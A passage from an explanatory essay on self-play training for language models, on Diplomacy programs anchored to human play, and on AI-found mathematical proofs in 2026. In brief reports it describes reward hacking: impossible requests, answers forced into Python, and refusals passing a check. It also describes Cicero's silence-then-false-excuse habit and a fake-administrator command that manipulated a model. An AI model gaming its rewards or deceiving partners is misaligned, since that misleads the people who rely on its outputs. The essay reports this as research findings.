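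The models declined partly because the majority answer was wrong more often as the questions got harder. Taking GPT-4o's answers as correct, Huang and colleagues estimated that the majority was right on 79% of the first round's questions and 63% of the third's. But wrong answers can't be the whole explanation. Using Gemini as the judge, they found that the 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 71% of its majority answers were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. They suspect that training a model only on its own output also narrows what it produces and amplifies its biases. When a single model played both roles, it declined after the first round.

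*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) extends self-play to problems without definite answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote requests and responded to them, while a second network scored the responses. The proposer received more reward when the responses scored badly, so it could gain reward by making impossible requests. After 1,000 rounds, it was asking for a working submarine that used only one 12-litre scuba tank.

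The solver also found a shortcut. With one scoring network, it learned to answer most requests in Python, even those unrelated to programming. Kuba and colleagues then had the original model rate each exchange for clarity and usefulness, and added the rating to both rewards. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the original in 40.6% of comparisons. If the original were compared with itself, it would win a third and tie a third. Ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing collection of requests, reached 40.9%, so self-set requests worked about as well as ready-made ones.

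### Bringing in outside information

In *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the proposer starts with a known answer, such as a person's name. It searches for facts about that person and writes a question that leads back to the name. The question counts only if the solver can answer it using the documents the proposer found. The solver then tries again with only a search engine, and the proposer gets a higher reward if the solver fails.

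Without the first step, the proposer could win by writing questions that have no answer. Training with this check improved search agents across a range of tests, whether or not they had already been through reinforcement learning. The check is still imperfect, because a question may have a second correct answer, and a solver that finds it will seem to have failed.

The most ambitious of these systems is SPADE, from August 2026. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, have one model write entire training environments in Python, including how each action changes the situation and what earns a reward. The model also writes a hint for each environment, then plays with and without it. The proposer's reward is based on the difference in average score:

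$$r = \bar{r}_{\text{with hint}} - \bar{r}_{\text{without hint}}$$

If the model always wins or always loses, the hint makes no difference and *r* is 0. In one environment, the average score rose from 0.30 to 0.65 with the hint, so *r* was 0.35. The difference can separate a hard task from an impossible one, which a low success rate alone can't do. But *r* would also be large for a game about guessing an arbitrary secret, from which the model would learn little. The full reward also favours environments that the model wins 40–60% of the time without the hint.

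SPADE raised the average score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 50.2 to 58.3 on eight tests, and the gains held until late in a run of 400 steps. Human-built environments with adjustable difficulty raised the average to 53.0. Most of SPADE's gain came from four sets of reasoning puzzles, with the largest rise on the mathematical ones. Scores on two mathematics competitions rose by only about one point each.

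The scores in the table come from different tests, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| System | Base model | What decides the result | Score before and after | How long the gain lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Python | 40.2 → 50.4 | Still improving after 200 steps |
| SPIRAL | Qwen3-4B-Base | Rules of the games | 34.0 → 44.5 | 400 steps |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | Majority of its own answers | 42.6 → 49.9 | Three rounds, then a fall |
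| Language Self-Play | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | A scoring network and its own ratings | 33% → 40.6% of comparisons won | Stable once it rated itself |
| SPADE | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Code that it wrote itself | 50.2 → 58.3 | Late into 400 steps |

### Why the problems get worse

SPADE's proposer normally reads passages from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science documents before it writes an environment. In a test, 100 of its environments were as varied as 68 completely different ones when it had these passages, but only as varied as 4 when it didn't. In the run without passages, the proposer at one point wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row, and the best average score was 53.5. Much of SPADE's advantage therefore depended on human text.

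Varied environments weren't enough to improve the model. In another version of the system, the proposer read the documents but received no training and kept no record of earlier environments. Its environments were as varied as the full system's, but the model's average score fell to 40.5, well below where it had started. This version lacked both the training and the record, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

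*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways such training goes wrong. In *concept drift*, the model trains on its own mistakes and moves further from the truth. In *diversity collapse*, its questions become more alike.

The second problem appeared in R-Zero. A measure of the questions' variety, based on pairs of neighbouring words, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then recovered, but only because the questions had become much longer, and longer questions contain more distinct pairs of words. The extra length also made the questions harder without requiring deeper reasoning.

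R-Few adds a small amount of human data. The proposer sees up to five human-written examples before it writes a question, and the solver trains on some of these examples too. The examples came from a collection of 232,000 questions and answers, of which R-Few used either 1% or 5%.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human examples | 48.2 | 53.7 |
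| R-Few, about 2,300 examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, about 11,600 examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| A separate model trained on the full collection | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With the human examples, the variety and length of the questions stayed stable. For the larger model, 5% of the collection worked as well as all of it, but the smaller model did better with the full collection. Some of the gain may come from training the solver on good examples. R-Few also delayed the plateau but did not remove it.

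A model can keep improving after three rounds even without human examples. *MM-Zero* (2026) describes a similar system for a model that works with images as well as text. The model's average score on visual mathematics was 50.7% before training, 54.1% after three rounds and 56.6% after five. A dependable check also seems to help. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a model that writes and solves optimisation problems, with specialised software to check the answers. The model performed about as well as the best earlier methods, most of which needed expert examples.

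### Why Go doesn't have this problem

In Go, the rules determine the winner correctly even when a player reaches a position that nobody has seen before. They did so even when the ring attack was used against KataGo. A program can therefore explore any position without making its reward less reliable.

A proposer that looks for hard problems will also find problems that the checker gets wrong. If the official answer is wrong, a good solver's answer will often differ from it, so the problem will look hard. The proposer then earns a reward for the mistake and learns to write more problems like it.

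*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator to write claims that a document didn't support, and a detector to spot them. The generator got a higher reward when the detector missed a claim, and the system labelled all of the generator's claims "unsupported". The generator could therefore get a high reward by writing a claim that the document did support. If the detector correctly accepted such a claim nine times out of ten, the system would count nine failures and give the generator a reward of 0.9, and the detector would then learn from the wrong label.

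To prevent this, Yang and colleagues required each claim either to leave out the known correct answer or to mention a name that wasn't in the document. The generator then produced empty answers and refusals, which passed because they left out the correct answer, so the researchers had to penalize those too.

Absolute Zero mostly avoids such errors because Python runs strange programs as reliably as ordinary ones. SPADE avoids them when the model invents a game, because the game's code defines the rules and so can't be wrong about who won. But if the model writes an environment about physics and gets a formula wrong, the solver will earn rewards for learning false physics.

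Even a perfect check of an answer doesn't show whether the problem was worth solving. Predicting the result of 50 multiplications in a row is hard for a language model and easy to check, but practising it is unlikely to lead to a new idea in mathematics. Go doesn't require this separate judgement, because winning is the only aim and any position that helps a player win is worth understanding.

Slides from ICML call this sort of training "Not Real Self-Play", on the grounds that it isn't zero-sum (in a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss), has no Nash equilibrium and is more like a model planning its own curriculum. That description fits R-Zero, whose proposer earns the most reward when the solver succeeds half the time, but not SPIRAL, which uses zero-sum games, or the first version of Language Self-Play, in which the proposer gained whatever the solver lost.

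### Better scores, but no new strategies so far

None of these systems has produced a strategy that is known to be new to people. The researchers measured success mainly with existing tests, and most of the questions had known answers. The SPADE paper lists this as a limitation. A solver could in principle have reached a known answer by an original method, but it would have received the same score as for a standard method. Finding out whether this happened would require comparing the solver's methods with human ones, as Silver and colleagues did with AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences.

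The lack of discoveries is only weak evidence against the approach, because the experiments were small. At its standard settings, SPADE's main run would have used about 2,400 environments and 192,000 attempts, far fewer than AlphaGo Zero's millions of games. The models also started far from the limits of human knowledge. A proposer that aims for a 50% success rate keeps its problems close to what the solver can already do, so the solver would have to work through a lot of known mathematics before it reached anything new.

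More computing power would allow longer runs, but R-Zero got worse when its training continued. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) studied how Absolute Zero's training changes a model. The SPADE paper cites their work for the idea of an "invisible leash", meaning that a proposer learning only from its own output can't get far beyond what it already knows. Python can supply some information from outside the model, as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero. Running a program can produce a result the model didn't expect, but the model still has to write a program whose result is worth knowing.

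## When the other players are people: the lesson of Diplomacy

A language model that sets its own problems deals only with copies of itself, as a Go program does in self-play. But much of what people do, such as negotiating a contract or driving through traffic, depends on what other people expect. Researchers have studied this difficulty most closely in Diplomacy, a board game about alliances. A program that learned the game only from self-play finished 32nd of 43 in a tournament with people.

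### How Diplomacy differs from Go

Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player wins by holding 18 of those. Each turn, the players secretly write orders for their units, then reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, carry an army across water or support another unit.

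All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support from another unit, which can belong to another player. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the game's design makes it impossible to win without help from others. But only one player can win outright, so alliances tend to break down. In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn. In *no-press* Diplomacy, they can't talk and can signal their intentions only through their orders.

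In two-player games such as Go, self-play can ignore how people play, because an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. That guarantee does not hold in six-player poker or Diplomacy. Pluribus still won at six-player poker, but Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues suggest in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that this may be because poker gives players few opportunities to cooperate.

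Players who cooperate in Diplomacy have to agree on how to do it. Suppose France and Germany both want to take a province from Austria. France could attack with German support, or Germany could attack with French support. Either plan works if both players follow it, but if both send support, nobody attacks. Programs that train together will settle on one convention, and people may have settled on another. Language is the extreme case, because nothing leads programs that invent their own way of communicating to arrive at English.

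### DORA, which learned without human games

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program, DORA, from random weights. A player often has more than 10<sup>20</sup> possible combinations of orders, so DORA's network proposes a small set of candidates and a search looks for an equilibrium among them. To find good combinations that the network doesn't propose, DORA takes a promising one, randomly changes the orders of the units around one location, and adds the best result to the candidates if it improves on the current plan. In the two-player version of the game, this raised DORA's Elo rating from 927 to 1,023. Trying completely random combinations raised it only to 956.

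That version pits France against Austria. DORA played 26 games against top human players and scored 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. But an adversary trained against a fixed copy of DORA beat it 90.5% of the time, a weakness like KataGo's.

In the seven-player game, the researchers put one program among six copies of another. Equally good players would average one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier program, had learned from human games.

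| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

In the last two rows, each of two DORA runs did badly among copies of the other, although both used the same method and no human data. Each had learned to cooperate with players who shared its conventions, which depended partly on chance. This is a more serious problem than AlphaZero's varying preferences in chess openings, because a chess player doesn't need the opponent to share them.

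### A penalty for leaving human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a remedy called *piKL*. They first train a network to imitate human players. Its policy, τ, serves as an anchor. The program then looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

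The first sum is the expected value of the program's actions. The second is the *KL divergence* from human play, which is zero when the two policies match and grows as the program favours actions that people rarely choose. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty for diverging from human play.

At the best π, the program can't gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. This means that Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for every action it plays, which gives

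$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \tau(a)\,\exp\!\big(Q(a)/\lambda\big)$$

Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, but A has a value of 0 and B has a value of 1. With λ = 1, A's weight is 0.9 × e<sup>0</sup> = 0.9 and B's is 0.1 × e<sup>1</sup> ≈ 0.27. Dividing each weight by their total gives the probability that the program chooses that action.

| Action | Human probability | Value | Program, λ = 1 | Program, λ = 0.1 |
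|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 90% | 0 | 76.8% | 0.04% |
| Unusual | 10% | 1 | 23.2% | 99.96% |

With the higher penalty, the program still mostly copies people, while with the lower one it almost always plays the better action. But if τ gives an action exactly zero probability, the program never plays it, however good it is.

In Diplomacy, an action's value also depends on what the other players choose. piKL therefore works in rounds. It calculates a policy for every player, samples their actions, updates the average value of each alternative, and repeats until the policies settle.

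In no-press Diplomacy, a program with λ = 0.1 predicted human moves about as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than a search with no penalty. Its opponents in these games were copies of the imitation network, so keeping slightly closer to human play made the program stronger among players who behaved like people.

### Diplodocus against human players

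In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) added piKL to self-play to produce Diplodocus. When Diplodocus predicts what the players will do, it treats them as a mixture, with λ ranging from 0.0001 for those who mostly pursue value to 0.1 for those who stick closely to human habits. When it chooses its own action, it uses 0.0001. It therefore predicts a good deal of ordinary human behaviour from others but is almost free to depart from that behaviour itself. On the first turn it uses 0.01 instead, which makes its openings more varied and more like human ones.

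The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, all playing anonymously. The table includes DORA and a program called BRBot. The ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games, and the margins are one standard error.

| Player | Rank by Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
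| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players. The evidence that human data helped is much stronger, because the 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three standard errors. An expert who reviewed the games without knowing which program was which thought DORA misjudged what people were likely to do. It didn't seem to allow for players who wanted revenge more than the best result. The experts also criticised DORA's tactics, so unfamiliar conventions may not have been its only problem.

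BRBot trained against a model of human play, with no penalty on its own actions, and its score was statistically indistinguishable from Diplodocus's. This complicates the case for the penalty, because much of the benefit may come from training against a model of human play rather than from acting like a human.

In a separate test among programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28–29% and BRBot only 18%. However, five of the eight programs in the pool used the same planning method as Diplodocus, which may have favoured it. In the same test, a program that started from human play and then trained by self-play without a penalty scored 15%, hardly better than DORA's 13%. Starting from human play wasn't enough, because self-play gradually replaced the conventions the program started with.

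### Cicero and negotiation

Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues built at Meta, plays the full game, including the messages between players. Its language model had 2.7 billion parameters and learned from the conversations in about 40,000 human games. A separate planner uses piKL to predict the other players and choose Cicero's orders. The planner gives the language model intended orders for Cicero and the message's recipient, and the model writes a message to match. Filters then remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would weaken Cicero's position.

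Other players' messages also affect the planner. If England promises to withdraw a fleet, the imitation policy assigns a higher probability to a withdrawal. But piKL also accounts for whether England would gain by breaking the promise, so Cicero's prediction doesn't depend on the message alone.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. No message during the games suggested that anyone had realised it was a program.

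Cicero's success seems to have come mainly from its moves. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, including top players. Cicero won nearly all of them, but it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the people. This time the players knew to look for a program, and they could reliably identify it.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which only some copies could send messages. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, which was within the margin of error. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Messages might matter more in games with people, but these results give little evidence that Cicero won its games because of its messages.

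The training method may explain this. Simulating conversations during self-play would have taken too much computation, so reinforcement learning improved Cicero's moves while its language model learned by imitation. Cicero therefore could not try a new style of persuasion thousands of times and keep what worked.

Cicero did develop one odd habit, which Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on it, describes in Dharna, Lu and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026). When Cicero planned a move that would annoy an ally, the filters sometimes rejected every honest message, so it wrote nothing. The next turn it would often apologise and say it hadn't seen the ally's message in time, and players often forgave it. Dharna and colleagues present this as a strategy that Cicero learned, but the silence came from the filters, and Zijlstra suspects the excuse came from the human messages in its training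 data.

### How much novelty survives

The formula for piKL gives an exact price for an unusual move. For the program to play it as often as a more usual one, its value has to be higher by

$$\lambda \,\log\frac{\tau(\text{usual})}{\tau(\text{unusual})}$$

AlphaGo estimated that a person would play move 37 about once in 10,000 times. If people chose a rival move 20% of the time, that move would be 2,000 times as likely as move 37, and the natural logarithm of 2,000 is about 7.6. The table shows how much better than the rival move 37 would have to be, on a scale where a win is worth 1.

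| Penalty | λ | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest that Diplodocus assumes for other players | 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Cicero's own choice of orders | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Diplodocus's own play after the first turn | 0.0001 | 0.00076 |

With λ = 0.1, the move would have to turn a likely loss into a likely win to be worth playing, but Diplodocus would play it for a gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point. The required gain also rises slowly with rarity, since a move that is ten times rarer needs only another 2.3λ. A light penalty therefore still allows plenty of new moves, provided the program considers them. When it plays, Diplodocus considers at most 30 combinations of orders for each player.

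Zijlstra's account of Diplodocus's play fits this calculation. Germany traditionally relies on armies, but when Diplodocus played Germany, it built mainly fleets early in the game and attacked Scandinavia, leaving its border with France weak. Most French players could have attacked but didn't, because they didn't see a Germany with mainly fleets as a threat. In one game as England, Diplodocus abandoned its entire homeland, later recaptured some of it, and finished in a very strong position.

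Zijlstra changed his own play as a result. When attacked, he now heads for areas that are easy to defend, such as Scandinavia and Iberia, instead of protecting his home centres. He says this helped him keep up with the program for a long time in one tournament. He still avoids its full German opening because it depends so heavily on one alliance, though he suspects it would improve his average score.

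This evidence is promising but incomplete by the three tests for a discovery. Nobody appears to have searched the record of human games for these strategies, as Silver and colleagues did for Go's corner sequences, and the evidence that they work comes largely from one player's recollections. The German opening may also have been known already, since Zijlstra says that people learn to avoid such all-in commitments as they gain experience. Diplodocus may have found value in an approach that good players had dismissed, which is the kind of novelty a human anchor allows most easily.

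Something similar happened in two-player poker without a human anchor. In 2017 the program Libratus beat top professionals while making enormous bets into small pots. According to its co-creator Noam Brown, good players had long ignored such bets because they associated them with bad players, but they now use them much more.

The experts who reviewed the Diplodocus tournament disagreed about how good Diplodocus's stranger moves were. One said that Diplodocus-Low made moves that people wouldn't be expected to make and that were stronger than a person's. Another called it very weak because it kept abandoning its own position for doubtful adventures. Each expert saw only seven of its games, and they saw different ones.

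### The same idea in cards and driving

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies piKL to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. A hint is useful only if the partner reads it as intended. The method models people of different skill levels, then trains a partner that plays well with them. The human anchor stays fixed, so the conventions for hints can't drift away from the ones people use.

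Driving has conventions too. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers through self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Without human data, the driver caused a collision in 2.1% of tests. Adding a penalty for departing from a policy trained on 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 0.7%. A model trained mainly by imitation on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of tests.

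The drivers with the penalty kept more distance and gave way at junctions. They took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a test, compared with 3.8 seconds for those without it. Speeding through narrow gaps was a good strategy under the reward alone, and the penalty was meant to remove it. The overall success rate hardly changed, because the drivers with the penalty left the road more often, in 1.4% of tests instead of 0.6%. The other road users were recordings of real traffic that couldn't react, so the tests don't show how people would respond.

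Cornelisse and colleagues use the KL divergence in the opposite direction from piKL. Their version heavily penalizes a policy for dropping something that people do, while piKL heavily penalizes it for adding something they don't. Jacob and colleagues used both directions, in different games, and didn't find the choice critical. *SPACeR* (2025) describes another self-play driving system that uses piKL's direction and also rewards each action according to how likely a human driver would be to take it.

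Another option is to write the conventions into the reward. Cornelisse and colleagues note that an earlier system, GIGAFLOW, produced natural driving without human examples, but needed nine separately tuned rewards. People still supplied the conventions, through rewards instead of examples.

### Language models as players

Today's language models can play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had different models each play 20 games as France against six copies of a small model. They found that larger models generally did better. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, which chooses orders for one unit at a time, towards an equilibrium strategy. They report that it outperformed Cicero with 1.5% as much training data.

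Duffy and colleagues also tested persuasion. One model played Turkey, which every other player regarded as an enemy, and tried to improve those relationships. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoned argument. A fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey worked about as often as the best honest or dishonest appeal and changed attitudes more than twice as much. A person would be unlikely to fall for it. The same small model played all the recipients, so other models might resist. But training a negotiator only against models like this one would reward it for learning the trick.

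People also bargain differently from language models. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in a game of conquest with private, non-binding deals. People preferred simpler deals and were significantly less reliable partners. They accepted 56.3% of offers without a counteroffer, compared with 67.6% for the models. Prompts based on these differences raised the models' win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%. A model that practised only with other models would probably trust human partners too much.

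### The penalty in language-model training

Developers often use the same formula as piKL when they penalise a language model for departing from a reference copy. In this setting, an action is a complete answer, τ is the reference model's policy and *Q* is the reward. Ideal training would therefore produce a model that gives each answer with probability proportional to τ × exp(reward/λ).

Suppose the reference model gives the only correct answer once in a million attempts. If that answer earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the ideal policy gives it about 2% of the time when the penalty's weight, λ, is 0.1, and 99.8% of the time when λ is 0.05. So the penalty doesn't necessarily rule out a rare answer, and often the bigger obstacle is that the model never produces it.

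The penalty has a more lasting effect on the choice between correct answers. If two methods earn the same reward, exp(reward/λ) is the same for both, so for any λ their relative odds stay as they were in the reference model, just as they do after filtering. To favour an original proof over a standard one, developers would have to reward something besides correctness, such as brevity or novelty.

DeepSeek penalized R1-Zero lightly for diverging from a reference model, and updated that model during training, using about 26 versions in all. Cicero's reference policy stayed fixed throughout self-play.

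A moving anchor suits mathematics because an answer can be correct even if people find the reasoning unfamiliar. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could still earn full reward after its reasoning had drifted from human conventions. A negotiator that drifted this way would lose its partners, so it needs either a fixed human anchor or regular practice with people.

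## Discoveries by language models and disputes over their originality

In 2026, language models solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades. These results are the closest parallel so far to AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences, but a solved problem doesn't by itself show that a model learned a new strategy as AlphaGo Zero did. It is now fairly easy to check whether a proof is correct and whether the result is new. Mathematicians disagree about whether the methods are new, and determining whether reinforcement learning produced the results requires training details that developers mostly keep private.

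### Checking the proofs

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers that an unreleased model had written on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) went through the release that week in *On mass-produced math*. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. For 42% of the problems, the release included a complete proof in Lean, so a computer had checked every step.

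OpenAI withdrew three of the papers for errors in less than a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that several AI results had needed retractions by late November, but none with a computer-checked Lean proof had.

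A Lean proof can still prove the wrong thing if the statement in Lean differs from the problem people wanted to solve. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the statements in the October release matched the original problems. A person can check this without following the proof. The statement of one of the most important results, about the Riemann zeta function, is only nine lines long and uses a definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library.

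The proof of the Riemann hypothesis received the most thorough checks. The hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread, had been open since 1859. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code and, according to 虎嗅网's *黎曼猜想被证明之后* ("After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis", 2026), only four pages of explanation. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he compiled all 175,187 files on his university's computers, confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, ran a second, independently written checker, and found no errors. Five days after the announcement, a group at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, and six different checkers accepted it.

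### Whether the results were new

A proof checker can't determine whether someone has already solved a problem. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, but it had found the solutions in published papers rather than discovering them itself.

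The main results of 2026 don't have this problem, because specialists had been watching the questions involved closely. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Noga Alon, a leading researcher in combinatorial geometry, believes that every mathematician in the field had thought about it. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called the disproof the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself.

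On some other problems, people were close behind AI or possibly ahead of it. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone of their own after hearing rumours that an AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in their field. On the day Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician Ravi Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, released a proposed proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had used no AI. A colleague had been examining it for months. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in the 940-page draft. It remains unsettled whether the argument works, but if it does, a person proved the hypothesis before AI did.

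A new theorem can also rest heavily on earlier work. On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it. Missing credit makes a method look more original than it is, and makes its originality hard to assess because readers have to work out which steps other people had already taken. OpenAI had promised better citations in future in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the October release.

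### Old tools in a new place

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if *n* points lie in a plane. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point has four neighbours at that distance, which gives about 2*n* pairs. A finer grid does better. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so each point in a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns all those distances into 1 and gives about 8*n* pairs. Numbers with more such sums give more pairs, up to about

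$$n^{\,1 + C/\log\log n}$$

where *C* is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had found arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs, where δ stays the same however large *n* becomes. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Erdős's grid depends on the *Gaussian integers*, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The two ways to write 65 as a sum of two squares correspond to two factorizations, (1 + 8*i*)(1 − 8*i*) and (4 + 7*i*)(4 − 7*i*). The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries and therefore produce more differences of length one. To show that suitable systems exist, it used infinite class field towers and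 Golod–Shafarevich theory, which specialists in algebraic number theory already knew well.

Mathematicians agree about these facts but disagree about how original the proof is. The number theorist Arul Shankar says it shows models can have "original ingenious ideas". But Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Several experts whom OpenAI consulted would have placed more value on a proof that Erdős was right, because it would probably have needed completely new insights. Bloom asked whether people now understand discrete geometry better, and answered "a moderated yes".

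The proof seems comparable to AlphaZero's queen sacrifice, in which the grandmaster knew both ideas but missed the combination. People have also reused the proof's idea, a test that move 37 did not clearly pass. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks, which they could hardly have done if the proof were a long calculation that worked only once.

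### Inside the Jacobian counterexample

The second major result of the summer can be checked by hand. A *polynomial map* takes a list of numbers and calculates a new list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Its *Jacobian determinant* measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, different inputs near that point give different outputs, so the map can be undone there. The Jacobian conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the entire map.

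Alpöge announced a counterexample on 20 July. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it with the proof checker Isabelle. They record that Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map, which is

$$\begin{aligned}
F(x,y,z) = \big(\,&(1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
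&y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
&2x - 3x^2y - x^3z\,\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet three different inputs give the output (−¼, 0, 0). The easiest to check is (0, 0, −¼), where every term containing *x* or *y* disappears. The other two are (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). Since three inputs give the same output, the map has no inverse.

It is much harder to see how anyone could have found the map. It has degree seven, so its determinant could have contained terms up to degree 18. The coefficients of all 1,329 possible nonconstant terms have to be zero, but three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust. The mathematician Terence Tao makes the same argument with slightly different counts in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog, What's new. He concludes that brute force would have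 been very unlikely to find such a map.

Tao then sets out a geometric explanation that people worked out afterwards. It starts with multiplication. Take a linear expression *L* and a quadratic expression *Q* in two variables, *s* and *t*:

$$L = as + bt, \qquad Q = cs^2 + dst + et^2$$

The product of *L* and *Q* is a cubic. Most cubics have three different linear factors, and any of the three could have been *L*, with the other two making up *Q*. So three different inputs usually give the same product.

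There is another, less useful way to get the same product, which is to double *L* and halve *Q*. To rule this out, the construction requires that

$$a^2e - abd + b^2c = 1$$

The left-hand side is the *resultant* of *L* and *Q*, and it equals zero exactly when *L* is also a factor of *Q*. Setting it to 1 therefore keeps *L* different from both factors of *Q*. If the cubic changes slightly, so do its factors, and it stays clear which one was *L*. This makes it possible to undo the multiplication near any given input, even though three inputs share each typical output. The Jacobian conjecture was that this couldn't happen, but it covered only maps whose inputs fill ordinary space.

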